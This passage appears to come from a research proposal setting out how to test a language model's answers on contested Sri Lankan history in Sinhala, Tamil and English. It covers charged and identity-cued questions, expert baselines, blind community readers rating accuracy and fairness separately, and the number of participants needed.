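1. People from every community write the questions, and the researchers put them to the model in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Each question also has a charged version, because Stray and colleagues found that charged questions led to answers that people liked less.
2. The researchers ask some of the Sinhala questions again with a sentence saying that the user is Tamil, and follow some answers with a request for more "balance", the kind of pressure that made several models fail in Kryshtal's study.
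3. Before anyone sees the answers, historians and lawyers from every community and from abroad write down what the evidence establishes and where it leaves a range.
4. Members of each community read the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They mark any statement they think is false and explain why, and the experts check these objections against the evidence.
5. Each reader then judges whether the answer states their own community's account as people who hold it would.

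Readers judge accuracy and fairness separately because some people will call a true statement unfair, or a flattering one true. An answer with a factual error should fail no matter how many people like it. Readers can also correct the experts, who may not know, for instance, that a village's residents call it by a different name from the official one.

The fairness results should stay separate for each community, since an average could hide one community's dissatisfaction. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "jury-pluralistic" for a test that records each judge's ratings before combining them. Publishing the ratings by community would let anyone who prefers a different rule for combining them apply it.

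Forty questions in three languages would produce 120 answers from each model, not counting the charged versions and follow-ups. If 20 people from each of the four largest communities judged every answer, and each person read 12, the test would need 800 people, far fewer than Stray and colleagues recruited. Twenty judges are too few to rate a single answer reliably, since the margin of error would be about 22 points. But 200 people from each community could show whether the model generally treats that community's account fairly. Judges would need careful translations of answers in languages they do not read, and bilingual checkers would have to confirm that the facts match across languages.

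The researchers could run the same test on all five forms of answer, using the own-community form as a baseline to measure how much approval the others lose. They should also measure what people learn, since a reader can approve of an answer without learning the other side's account. After reading, a Sinhalese participant could write down how Tamils see the end of the war, and a Tamil participant how Sinhalese see it. People from the community described would then judge whether they recognised their own view in the description.
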